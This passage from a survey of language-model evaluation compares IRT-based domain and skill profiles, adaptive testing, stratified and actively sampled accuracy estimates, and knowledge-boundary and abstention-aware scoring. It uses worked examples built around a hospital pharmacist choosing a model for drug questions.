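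To check the curves, Luo and colleagues calibrated the items on 57 models, estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the items, and predicted its answers to the other 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time with the screened items and 81.2% with all 1,100. Screening removes the least predictable items, probably from the held-out questions too, so some of this gain may come from easier predictions. Both versions fitted each topic separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether 11 abilities predict better than one. When the topic abilities were averaged into an overall ranking, it agreed with six outside medical leaderboards as well as a ranking by accuracy did, or slightly better, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

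The topic profiles are more striking. GPT-5 came first overall and in 8 of the 11 topics, but it scored 1.05 in communication skills, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 2.04. Kimi K2 is 12th overall in the paper's text and 10th or 11th in its tables, and it scored only 0.58 in respiratory and renal medicine.

This contrast could be noise. Suppose the 31 communication items have a discrimination of 1.5 and provide half the maximum information on average, since they cannot match both models' abilities at once. The standard error is then about 0.34 for each ability and 0.48 for the difference between them. Kimi K2's lead of 0.99 is roughly two standard errors, or about six more right answers out of 31. Luo and colleagues found it among results for 15 models in 11 topics, where a few deviations of that size would occur by chance.

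Noise is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, though. GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 by about 1.5 on average across all topics but trails it by 1.0 on this one, a difference of about five standard errors. GPT-5 is probably weaker on these 31 questions than its overall rank suggests, but Kimi K2's lead on them could be much smaller than reported, or absent. Luo and colleagues advise caution about this topic.

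Scores are also hard to compare across topics, because zero is the average of the same 71 models in every topic, even if all of them know far more cardiology than biostatistics. Luo and colleagues note that the top 15 models average only 0.89 in communication and describe the topic as a challenge for models generally. But that figure shows only that these 15 lead the other 56 by less in communication than in other topics. It doesn't measure how many communication questions any of them can answer.

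Screening narrows the range of questions that a topic score covers. In a two-parameter model, a loading of 0.30 corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.5. At that discrimination, the 90% threshold is more than four units below the model's ability, so most of the rejected items have no useful threshold. Removing them makes the remaining curves more trustworthy, but users can't screen the questions they meet at work. If someone asks a model the full range of communication questions, the threshold would apply to about a third of them. The screening is also imprecise. With only 71 models, a correlation can easily be off by 0.1 or more, so many items near the cut-off could have fallen on either side.

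The topics may also not match the ones the user needs. MEDIRT's 11 topics are mostly organ systems, and none is pharmacology. Luo and colleagues warn that a cardiology score would be impossible to interpret if its questions mixed anatomy, reading heart traces and pharmacology. A pharmacist would want the pharmacology questions from every organ system and few of the others.

### Letting domains inform each other

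Models good at one subject are usually good at others, and fitting each topic separately leaves this information unused. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, measured this on 56 subjects from MMLU, using answers from 4,272 models to 13,232 questions. The median correlation in accuracy between two subjects was 0.916. The subjects range from 91 to 1,534 questions, so the small ones stand to gain the most from using data from the others.

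Their model, published in October 2026, gives each language model a separate ability θₜ in each domain t. The chance of a correct answer depends only on that ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθₜ + d)))

This is the two-parameter curve again, with an easiness *d* equal to −ab. The domains influence each other through a general ability, which Xie and colleagues define as the set of scores closest on average to the scores in all the domains. They measure a domain's distance from it as

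sₜ = √(1 − r²)

where *r* is the correlation, across models, between ability in the domain and general ability. They then choose all the abilities and item values together to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ Lₜ/Jₜ + λ Σ sₜ

*Lₜ* measures how badly the curves fit the answers in domain t, and *Jₜ* is the number of items there. λ controls how much the domains borrow from each other. When it is zero, each domain's ability is estimated separately, and when it is very large, all 56 abilities become equal. Xie and colleagues chose λ by how well the model predicted held-out answers, and the value they chose lay between these extremes.

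The subjects' median distance from general ability was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.994. Clinical knowledge was at 0.001 and professional psychology at 0.000, so their separate estimates are nearly identical to the general one. Mathematics and physics were further away, with college mathematics the furthest at 0.749, a correlation of about 0.66. When the researchers forced all the subjects onto one scale, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. A single scale therefore seems adequate for many subjects in this set but clearly wrong for a few.

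These models may be more alike than the ones people choose between today, because about 98% are community variants of a fairly small number of base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around seven billion parameters. The fitted curves were also flat for a fifth of the items. Models got only 17% of these right on average, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the hardest questions contribute almost nothing to the estimates.

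A simpler version of the borrowing, with a normal distribution in place of the penalty, is easy to follow by hand. Suppose ability in renal dosing and ability in the rest of medicine correlate at 0.9 across models. One model's ability in the rest of medicine is 1.5, measured precisely. Before it answers any renal question, the best guess for its renal ability is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It then answers ten renal questions. On their own, these would put its ability at −0.5 with a total information of 4, a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each value by its precision gives

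θ = (1.35/0.19 − 0.5 × 4) / (1/0.19 + 4) = 0.55

Borrowing lowers the standard error from 0.50 to 0.33, which would otherwise take about 23 questions instead of ten. For a typical model, this is a gain. But if this model is weak on renal dosing, with a true ability of −0.5, the estimate is more than a full unit too high, and the smaller standard error makes the mistake harder to suspect. With a discrimination of 1.5, the calculated 90% threshold rises from −1.96 to −0.91, where the model is right only 65% of the time. It would take about 100 renal questions to bring the estimate down to −0.28.

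Xie and colleagues' penalty can hide such a weakness even more. It depends on the scores of all 4,272 models at once, so a domain merges with general ability when models as a group rank the same way on both. If one model had a serious gap in clinical knowledge, the correlation between clinical and general ability would barely change, and that model's clinical estimate would stay close to its general ability. In the researchers' simulations, borrowing across domains gave more accurate domain abilities than separate fitting at every level of difference between domains they tried. However, they averaged the errors over all models, whereas a user checking one model for gaps cares about exceptions to the group pattern.

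Other multidimensional IRT models let a single question draw on several abilities. With two, the usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

The abilities add up, so a high θ₁ can compensate for a low θ₂. Rotating the two ability axes and adjusting the discriminations to match leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the answers alone don't determine which direction is "pharmacology" and which is "arithmetic".

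In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained IRTNet, a neural version of multidimensional IRT with 232 to 1,024 abilities per model, and compared each ability across runs. The correlations were about zero. Rotating the runs into the best possible alignment raised them only to between 0.10 and 0.43. IRTNet still predicted answers well, but a user couldn't use any one of its abilities as a domain score.

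### Naming the skills

Cognitive diagnosis models avoid this problem by starting from a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question requires. Each row is a question, each column is a named skill, and a 1 means the question requires that skill. Because the table ties every estimate to particular questions, the axes cannot rotate freely.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use one of the simplest versions, known as DINA. A model either has a skill or lacks it:

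P = c if the model has every skill the question needs; P = g if it lacks any of them

Here *g* allows for lucky guesses, and *c* is below 1 to allow for slips. Skills can't compensate for each other, which suits many dosing questions because good arithmetic can't make up for not knowing the maximum dose.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 903 hard competition problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, using answers from 2,765 models. They grouped the problems by the similarity of their text and worked solutions, which gave 28 skills and a first draft of the table. The fitting procedure then revised the table wherever it did not fit the models' answers. For a problem asking for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve, the draft listed only a skill concerning the range of functions. The revised table added solving equations, which the solution requires. The 28 skills allow about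 268 million combinations of mastery, so the procedure updates one skill at a time instead of comparing every combination.

The fitted slip rates are so large that, on average, a model with all the skills a problem needs still gets it wrong about half the time. "Mastery" here separates better models from worse ones, but it doesn't imply a success rate close to 90%. DINA also has no scale of difficulty within a skill, so it can't show how hard a question has to be before a model becomes unreliable.

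SkillEval, Arda and colleagues' system, grades a model from 0 to 1 on each skill and gives each question a difficulty on the skills it needs. It covers 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, which test mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills for each question, and the researchers merged its 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. Three people with engineering degrees checked a sample of 780 entries in the resulting table of questions and skills, and their majority vote accepted 83.6%, which leaves about one entry in six doubtful.

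The profiles are stable, with a correlation of 0.96 for each skill across retraining runs. They also help in choosing a model for each question. Picking the one with the best predicted chance of answering correctly gave 65.5% correct answers over three training runs, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. But on questions that were already calibrated, an ordinary two-parameter model with one ability predicted answers better than the 100-skill profile. In Arda and colleagues' comparison, a right answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one 86% of the time with the two-parameter model and 82% with the profile. This isn't a clean test of one ability against many, because the two-parameter model fits each question's difficulty from the answers, while SkillEval infers it from the wording. It does show that good item values can matter more than a detailed profile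 for predicting answers.

SkillEval's profile gives no information about skills outside its table. The researchers trained a version without two of the benchmarks and used it to predict the answers on those two. Overall, it did no better than chance. It worked reasonably well on the benchmark whose skills overlapped with the training questions, but on the other it was worse than random selection at picking models.

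Skills that few questions test are hard to estimate, even when the skill table includes them. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines a skill table with multidimensional IRT to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. Nineteen of these abilities had more than ten questions in each of three benchmarks, and for 14 of the 19, the estimates correlated at least moderately between every pair of benchmarks. The weak results were concentrated among abilities with fewer than ten questions. In SkillEval, 36% of the skills have fewer than ten questions.

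Zhang and colleagues also extended the method to physics, chemistry and computer science. Their predictions on unseen questions easily beat those of a one-ability model, but that model was at a large disadvantage because they gave every unseen question the same difficulty. With a single ability estimate, it assigned every question the same probability of a correct answer.

### Scales written in words

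All the profiles so far depend on the other models in the sample. Zhou and colleagues wanted scales that would not change when new models arrive, so they described each level of demand in words instead of estimating difficulty from models' answers. Each of their 18 scales runs from 0 to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. Eleven scales describe abilities such as logical reasoning, five describe areas of knowledge, and two describe other sources of difficulty, such as a task's length. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

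Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions met the condition, and the estimated ability was 4.3.

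Written difficulty levels let people apply a threshold to new questions. A pharmacist with a new question doesn't know its difficulty on MEDIRT's scale, because no models have answered it, but could compare it with the written descriptions and judge whether it is closer to level 3 or level 5. Reading the curve at 90% instead of 50% would then give a reliability threshold expressed in those levels, provided the curve fits well at 90%.

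The knowledge scales are broad, however. Medicine shares "applied sciences" with law, education, business and most of engineering, so a model could know a lot about contracts and little about drugs without this showing in the profile. A dosing question that requires more arithmetic than medical knowledge wouldn't count towards the knowledge curve. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that others could add to them, and a pharmacology scale would need its own descriptions and enough rated questions at each level.

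### Profiles from an adaptive test

Most of these profiles come from complete data. Luo and colleagues gave every model all 1,100 questions, and Zhang and colleagues also used complete benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used their full set too, although they report consistent results from a smaller selection. The multi-domain model and the DINA model have no adaptive version yet, but both teams suggest one as future work. A separate model for each topic needs no new method, since Li and colleagues have already run ATLAS on single MMLU subjects.

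SkillEval is the only skill-table method here that its developers have run adaptively. They trained it on 3,048 models, then tested it on 200 others, each starting with the average profile. The test chose questions whose outcome was uncertain, favouring those that needed several skills. After each answer, it updated the whole profile using the correlations between skills among the training models. The table compares this way of choosing questions with random selection. Error is the average distance, in percentage points, between predicted and actual accuracy on the five benchmarks. Agreement is the correlation between each skill's estimate and its estimate from all 7,618 available answers, averaged over skills.

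| Questions asked | Error: random | Error: adaptive | Agreement: random | Agreement: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Twenty adaptive questions predict benchmark scores as well as 100 random ones. Using all 7,618 answers only reduces the error to 4.2 points, so a short test is already nearly as accurate as the full set. Estimating the profile of abilities across domains takes far more questions. After 100 adaptive questions, the profile estimates correlate at 0.53 with those from the full set, which means they share little more than a quarter of their variance.

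The test mostly measures a model's general ability and estimates the rest from what similar models can do. Covering all 100 skills in 20 questions would take at least five skills per question, but the average question in the bank requires only 1.5. Many of the skill estimates are therefore based on answers to questions about other skills, as in the renal example, where the model had not yet answered any questions about kidneys.

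## The case for sampling questions and estimating accuracy directly

A pharmacist can also estimate a model's accuracy on drug questions by asking it a random sample of them and counting the right answers. Suppose a hospital has logged 10,000 drug questions from its staff, and a model correctly answers 90 of 100 drawn at random. Its estimated accuracy on the whole log is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points. This calculation doesn't require a difficulty rating for each question or the assumption that a single ability underlies the answers. The hospital can compare the estimate with its pass mark for drug questions.

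Supporters of direct sampling think most users want this percentage, because it shows how often the model will be wrong on the questions they ask. Calculating that error rate from an ability estimate requires the item curves.

### How IRT changes what a test measures

Developers often adopt IRT so they can ask fewer questions, but it also changes what they measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score means little until the tester has defined capability. Most benchmarks implicitly follow classical test theory, in which a score is the true score (average performance over the questions) plus random error. In IRT, capability is θ, which can differ between models with the same accuracy.

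Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven small open models on eight tasks. The rankings mostly agreed. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. The two ATLAS models with equal scores but different abilities would be wrong equally often for someone whose questions resembled WinoGrande.

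Jo and Wilson point out that averaging also assumes a theory, since it treats every question as equally informative about capability. They do not conclude that accuracy is the better measure. Their objection is fair against anyone who uses a percentage to measure general medical competence, but it has less force against the hospital, which only wants to know how many of its 10,000 questions the model would get right.

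### Asking more questions where answers vary

Simple random sampling can waste questions on material the model nearly always gets right. Survey statisticians worked out how to reduce this waste long before language models existed. They divide the population into groups, called strata, sample each one separately and weight the results by the size of each stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the best-known rule for dividing up the sample to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Under Neyman allocation, the number of questions from a stratum is proportional to

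N × S

where *N* is the number of questions in the stratum and *S* is the standard deviation of the scores there. For right-or-wrong answers, S = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy in that stratum.

Suppose 8,000 of the hospital's questions are routine and 2,000 involve complex dosing. The model gets 98% of the routine ones right and 60% of the complex ones, or 90.4% overall. The table shows three ways to use 100 questions.

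| Plan | Routine questions | Complex questions | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 80 | about 20 | 2.9 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 80 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 53 | 47 | 2.1 |

A simple random sample would need about 197 questions to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Suppose the model gets 52 of the 53 routine questions and 28 of the 47 complex ones right. The raw score is 80%, which is far too low because complex questions make up nearly half the test but only a fifth of the log. Weighting fixes this:

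0.8 × 52/53 + 0.2 × 28/47 = 90.4%

The hospital doesn't know the two accuracies in advance, so it has to estimate them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a pilot of ten questions per stratum. If the model gets all ten routine questions right, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula would assign no more routine questions. The procedure therefore adds half a right answer and half a wrong one to each stratum's pilot results. With ten out of ten routine questions right and six out of ten complex ones, it would divide the remaining 80 questions about 50 to 30, for totals of 60 and 40, which still give a standard error of about 2.1 points.

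The same correction works when every question has its own probability of selection. A question drawn at half the usual rate, for example, counts double. The weighted average is then unbiased (right on average over repeated tests), as long as every question has some chance of selection. An adaptive test that always picks the most informative question doesn't meet this condition. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, raw accuracy on the most informative MMLU questions was about 6 points below accuracy on the full benchmark when all questions had the same discrimination, and about 8 points above it under the 2PL. Weighting can't correct this bias, because the omitted questions had no chance of being selected.

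The two approaches nevertheless favour similar questions. Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), while the best sampling rate for estimating accuracy is proportional to its square root, which falls more slowly. A question the model has a 99% chance of getting right provides only 4% as much information about θ as one with the same discrimination that it has a 50% chance of getting right, but a direct sample would still include it about 20% as often. Direct sampling therefore uses more of the test on questions the model is likely to get right, which are the ones a careful user would want to ask.

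### Learning from earlier models without trusting them

Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) uses the results of earlier models to choose questions, but its confidence intervals don't depend on the new model resembling them. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, describe each model by a list of numbers *u* and each question by a list *v*, and predict the chance of a correct answer as

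p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·v))

This is close to multidimensional IRT. FAQ learns the question values from earlier models and updates *u* for the new model after every answer. It first gives priority to questions that are most informative about the new model, and later to those with the most uncertain outcomes. It also selects some questions uniformly at random, 5% by default, so that any question can still be chosen.

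Each answer then gives its own estimate of accuracy on the whole bank:

φ = average p̂ over the bank + (z − p̂) / (Nq)

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *N* is the number of questions in the bank, and *q* is the probability of drawing the question. Suppose the average prediction is 85%, and FAQ draws a question with p̂ = 0.7 at twice the uniform rate, so Nq = 2. A right answer gives φ = 1.00 and a wrong one gives 0.50. Either value alone is a poor estimate of accuracy, but FAQ reports the average over all the questions it draws. If the predictions are too optimistic, the second term is negative on average by exactly the amount needed to correct them, so bad predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

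Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 21,600 questions, divided into two banks. They used results from the older half of the models as the history and tested the newer half, with 100 repetitions each. When the histories were complete, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision. FAQ beat the best competing method by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, even though the researchers chose that competitor after seeing the results. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, including for the most recent models.

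The largest saving is somewhat overstated. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, Wu and colleagues equate 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ with 7,515 sampled uniformly. But a uniform sample that never repeats a question gains extra precision as it uses up the bank, so about 5,000 questions at most would match FAQ, which is still more than three times as many as FAQ uses.

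FAQ's advantage also depends heavily on the history of earlier results. It was only modest when 0.1% of those results were available. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, FAQ had no earlier results and relied on similarities to questions in MMLU-Pro. Its gain over uniform sampling was at most a factor of 1.32. The main experiments used at least about 240 questions per model, far more than the few dozen in a typical ATLAS test, and the mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples.

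Past results may be least useful for the newest models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, the better of two IRT-based methods had an error 30% lower than the plain average of a random sample, and a regression fitted to randomly chosen questions had an error 37% lower than that average. When the new models were stronger than all the old ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average. A method introduced in the paper did, but its gains were modest. Like FAQ, it predicts every answer and then corrects the prediction using the errors on the sample.

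*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) disputes the pessimistic part of this, reporting that careful selection improves on random selection and that several methods reliably beat the plain average, in tests that included models outside the range of the old ones. Its method stops automatically once the estimate has settled and its uncertainty is below a chosen limit. But the method goes back to random selection when many questions have identical results across the past models, because those results can't distinguish the questions. Its uncertainty estimate also assumes that the new model behaves like earlier ones, so it lacks FAQ's guarantee.

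### Saving experts' time

FAQ needs a bank of questions with an answer key and results from earlier models. The hospital's log has no answer key or earlier results, so a pharmacist must check each of the model's answers, and that time is the main cost. Active testing is a family of methods for choosing which answers to check, usually using a second, cheaper model called a surrogate.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave the surrogate a few labelled examples, then selected questions more often if they expected a larger loss on them. They used weights to correct for the unequal selection. They tested this on versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3, using text-classification tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The method reduced error by a median of 32% relative to random selection, and a surrogate with 7 billion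 parameters worked for a model ten times larger. But the method evaluated the strongest model poorly on one dataset with many incorrect labels. Its 95% intervals for the size of the error were also too narrow, and contained the true value 88% of the time.

Individual weights can backfire when the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model finds hard. The question is then unlikely to appear, but if it does, a single failure carries a huge weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that such weights did no better than random selection once models wrote out their answers. They replaced the weights with strata. A surrogate answers every question ten times, and questions on which its answers disagree to a similar degree go into the same stratum. Each stratum then gets questions in proportion to

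N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where *p* is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is never above 0.5, so the 0.75 keeps the allocation cautious. No stratum's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, with an average of 23%. For the hardest science questions in GPQA, that meant 22 instead of 30.

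Choosing which questions to check can also improve accuracy estimates in medicine, though a model's own confidence is a poor basis for the choice. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets and one science dataset as statements to judge true or false. Their best selection rule reduced the estimation error for Llama 3.1 8B by about 40% on average compared with random selection. Choosing by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the average error, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, the error was 4.5 times as high.

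An overconfident automatic scorer can also make estimates from a stratified sample less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 human judgements for each. They allocated more judgements to strata where an automatic scorer seemed less confident. Compared with sampling strata in proportion to their size, this halved squared error for one system and increased it by 72% for another. In the second case, the scorer's confidence was so high in its top stratum that the stratum got five judgements instead of 25, although human judges had accepted only 77% of the answers there.

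A pilot can catch such mistakes, but using the same answers to set the allocation and calculate the final estimate creates a different problem. In the same experiments, a cautious version of this approach improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata, which seems sensible for a hospital without good advance information about where the model fails. It gives up some possible savings, but it prevents an overconfident scorer from leaving a stratum with too few questions.

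### When the pool of questions changes

The usual reply from proponents of IRT is that a percentage depends on the questions as much as on the model. If one hospital's model scores 90% on routine requests and another's scores 75% on intensive-care requests, the second model may well be better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that accuracy treats all items equally. If the items were calibrated on a common scale, the two hospitals could compare their models despite asking different questions.

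Stratifying the questions partly answers the objection. The model in the worked example got 98% of routine questions and 60% of complex ones right. If another hospital's questions are half routine and half complex, the model's expected accuracy there is 79%. This prediction needs no ability scale, but it assumes that "complex" covers the same mix of questions in both hospitals. IRT can make finer adjustments if the question difficulties are known and the response curves are right. A hospital that can sample its own questions has little reason to rely on either method's assumptions.

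### Deciding which questions count

Neither approach helps if the pool of questions doesn't resemble what people ask. FAQ's guarantee covers accuracy on a particular question bank, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark collections may not represent users' queries. Active testing has the same limit. Berrada and colleagues note that a random sample from a pool gives an unbiased estimate for a wider population only if the pool itself was a random sample of that population.

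Even a sound pool leaves uncertainty about questions outside it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider universe of similar ones. If a model answers all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and gets 90% right, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is still about plus or minus four points. In tests of 22 leading models, two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work. A statistical model that includes question difficulty can narrow these intervals, but only by adding assumptions.

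Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of anything, though. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher shash42 notes that they tend to be tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically, so a score of 90% rarely means that a model can do 90% of the tasks the benchmark is named after. Jo and Wilson describe a benchmark as sampling first questions and then ways to phrase them. Most benchmarks have only one phrasing per question, written by the same few people, and models can be sensitive to phrasing. Questions from a log of real use are in the users' own words, including their abbreviations and typing errors.

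Even with a log, the hospital must still decide whether a question that staff ask 50 times counts once or 50 times, and whether a fatal dosing error counts the same as a misspelt brand name. If it drops questions on which its pharmacists disagree, it probably removes some of the hardest. The log may also go out of date, because staff who come to trust the model may start asking it harder questions.

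The log may lack some kinds of questions. Suppose it comes from adult wards, where the model gets 95% of questions right, but a fifth of future questions will concern children, and the model gets only 60% of those right. Its accuracy in use will be 88%. A larger sample from the adult log would give a more precise estimate of the 95%, but it wouldn't reveal the lower accuracy on questions about children, and neither would an ability estimate from the same log.

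## The case for judging single questions instead of whole domains

A language model may give the correct maximum daily dose for one common painkiller and a made-up one for another, even though both doses appear in the same textbooks and an examiner would rate the two questions about equally hard. Supporters of judging single questions think every topic contains this mix of known and unknown facts. If they are right, a pharmacist may learn that a model gets 90% of drug questions right, or that it is reliable up to a certain difficulty, and still not know whether to believe a particular answer. The pharmacist would need a signal about each answer, such as the model's confidence, or a model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

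### What researchers mean by a knowledge boundary

A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the facts it knows and the facts it doesn't. It sorts individual facts, unlike a reliability threshold or a domain pass mark. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the boundary so that it doesn't depend on how a question is worded. They treat a fact as the set of all the ways of asking for it, and choose a minimum probability above 50% for the correct answer. If the model reaches that minimum with every wording, its knowledge of the fact is prompt-agnostic. If it does so with only some wordings, the knowledge is prompt-sensitive, and if it does so with none, the fact is unanswerable. A fact lies inside the boundary if at least one wording works.

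Wording made a large difference to the small models of the time. Yin and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a collection of facts called KAssess. The model gave the right answer for 24% of the facts when they picked one wording of each at random, 50% when success with any of the collection's wordings counted, and 70% when an algorithm searched for the best wording. The algorithm adjusts the prompt to make the right answer more probable, penalises changes in meaning and converts the result back into words. To check that it wasn't just feeding the model the answers, they also ran it on false facts. Llama 2 then gave the false answer 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for plain questions.

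This search needs the right answer in advance, so a pharmacist can't use it on a new question. The boundary is also too generous for practical use, because someone who types a question once, in their own words, can only count on the facts that the model gets right with every wording.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) allows for this stricter standard by distinguishing three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right with every wording testers have tried. The parametric boundary contains the facts it would get right with at least one wording, whether or not anyone has tried it, and the universal boundary contains everything people know. Testers can observe only the outward boundary directly, and it can shrink as they try more wordings.

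The survey also reviews signals that might show which side of the boundary a question falls on. Testers can look at the probabilities the model gives to its words, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers match, or ask the model how confident it is. They can also train a separate classifier on the model's internal activations. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't access the activations, so it has to rely on what the model writes.

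### Searching with generated questions

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, look for the boundary by having one model question another. The questioner, GLM-4-9B, writes a question on a chosen topic, and a smaller model with six or seven billion parameters answers it. The program then calculates the entropy of the answer, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible words:

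E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

Here *P(w)* is the probability of the word w. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one word and high when many seem about equally likely. The questioner's reward is the change in entropy since the previous answer:

r = |E(previous) − E(current)|

Wang and Lu describe this as a reward for reducing entropy, though the formula rewards an increase just as much. The program uses the rewards to update its estimate of the value of asking each question next, given the conversation so far. It usually asks the question with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random to reach new areas. A round ends when the entropy falls below a cut-off or the program reaches its question limit, and the next round starts from a new random question.

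Questions with an entropy of 40 or less count as within the model's knowledge, and those with 170 or more count as beyond it. Only about a fifth of more than 2,000 answers fell in between, which Wang and Lu take as evidence that the boundary is narrow.

The examples suggest that the method partly measures something other than knowledge. The questions "beyond" the model's knowledge include what challenges telemedicine might face in future and whether human creativity has limits. Good answers to these can start in many ways, so high entropy is natural. Length probably matters too. The entropy of a single choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words is at most about 17, even in bits, so values near 200 must be sums over many words. A long answer can therefore score high even when the model is fairly sure of each word.

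Low entropy can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can be confident and wrong. Wang and Lu sort their questions by entropy alone, without checking the answers. One question they place "within" the model's knowledge is which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, but there were several such wars, ended by different treaties. In a separate test, they used entropy on three existing collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its score, the average of accuracy on the answerable questions and the share of unanswerable ones it flagged, was between 67% and 70%. That was better than seven other measures of confidence, but far from a reliable guide to a single question.

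An adaptive test can generalise from a few answers because its calibrated item bank has an answer key and a difficulty for every question. Knowledge Boundary Discovery provides neither, so its results apply only to the questions on its two lists. However, it can write questions on topics that have no item bank, and a model is less likely to have memorised those questions. It might work best for suggesting weak spots, with a pharmacist checking the answers.

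### Why it matters whether a model declines

Suppose a pharmacist asks two models 100 drug questions each. The first answers them all and gets 80 right. The second gets 40 right and two wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 58. The first model is more accurate, but it gives the pharmacist 20 wrong answers without warning. The second is right in 95% of the answers it gives, and the pharmacist knows which 58 questions to look up. Its answers can be trusted even though its accuracy in the domain is only 40%, but it saves much less work.

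Most benchmarks give no credit for this kind of caution. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, so guessing can only help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a scoring rule that makes guessing costly. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence the user requires. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

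p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A user who requires 50% confidence should deduct one point for a wrong answer, and a user who requires 90% should deduct nine.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 difficult short-answer questions that GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources. They cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

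Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model for the domain they work in. This conclusion supports testing each domain separately at least as much as it supports judging single questions, since a health score doesn't show which health questions a model will get wrong.

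### Reading the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

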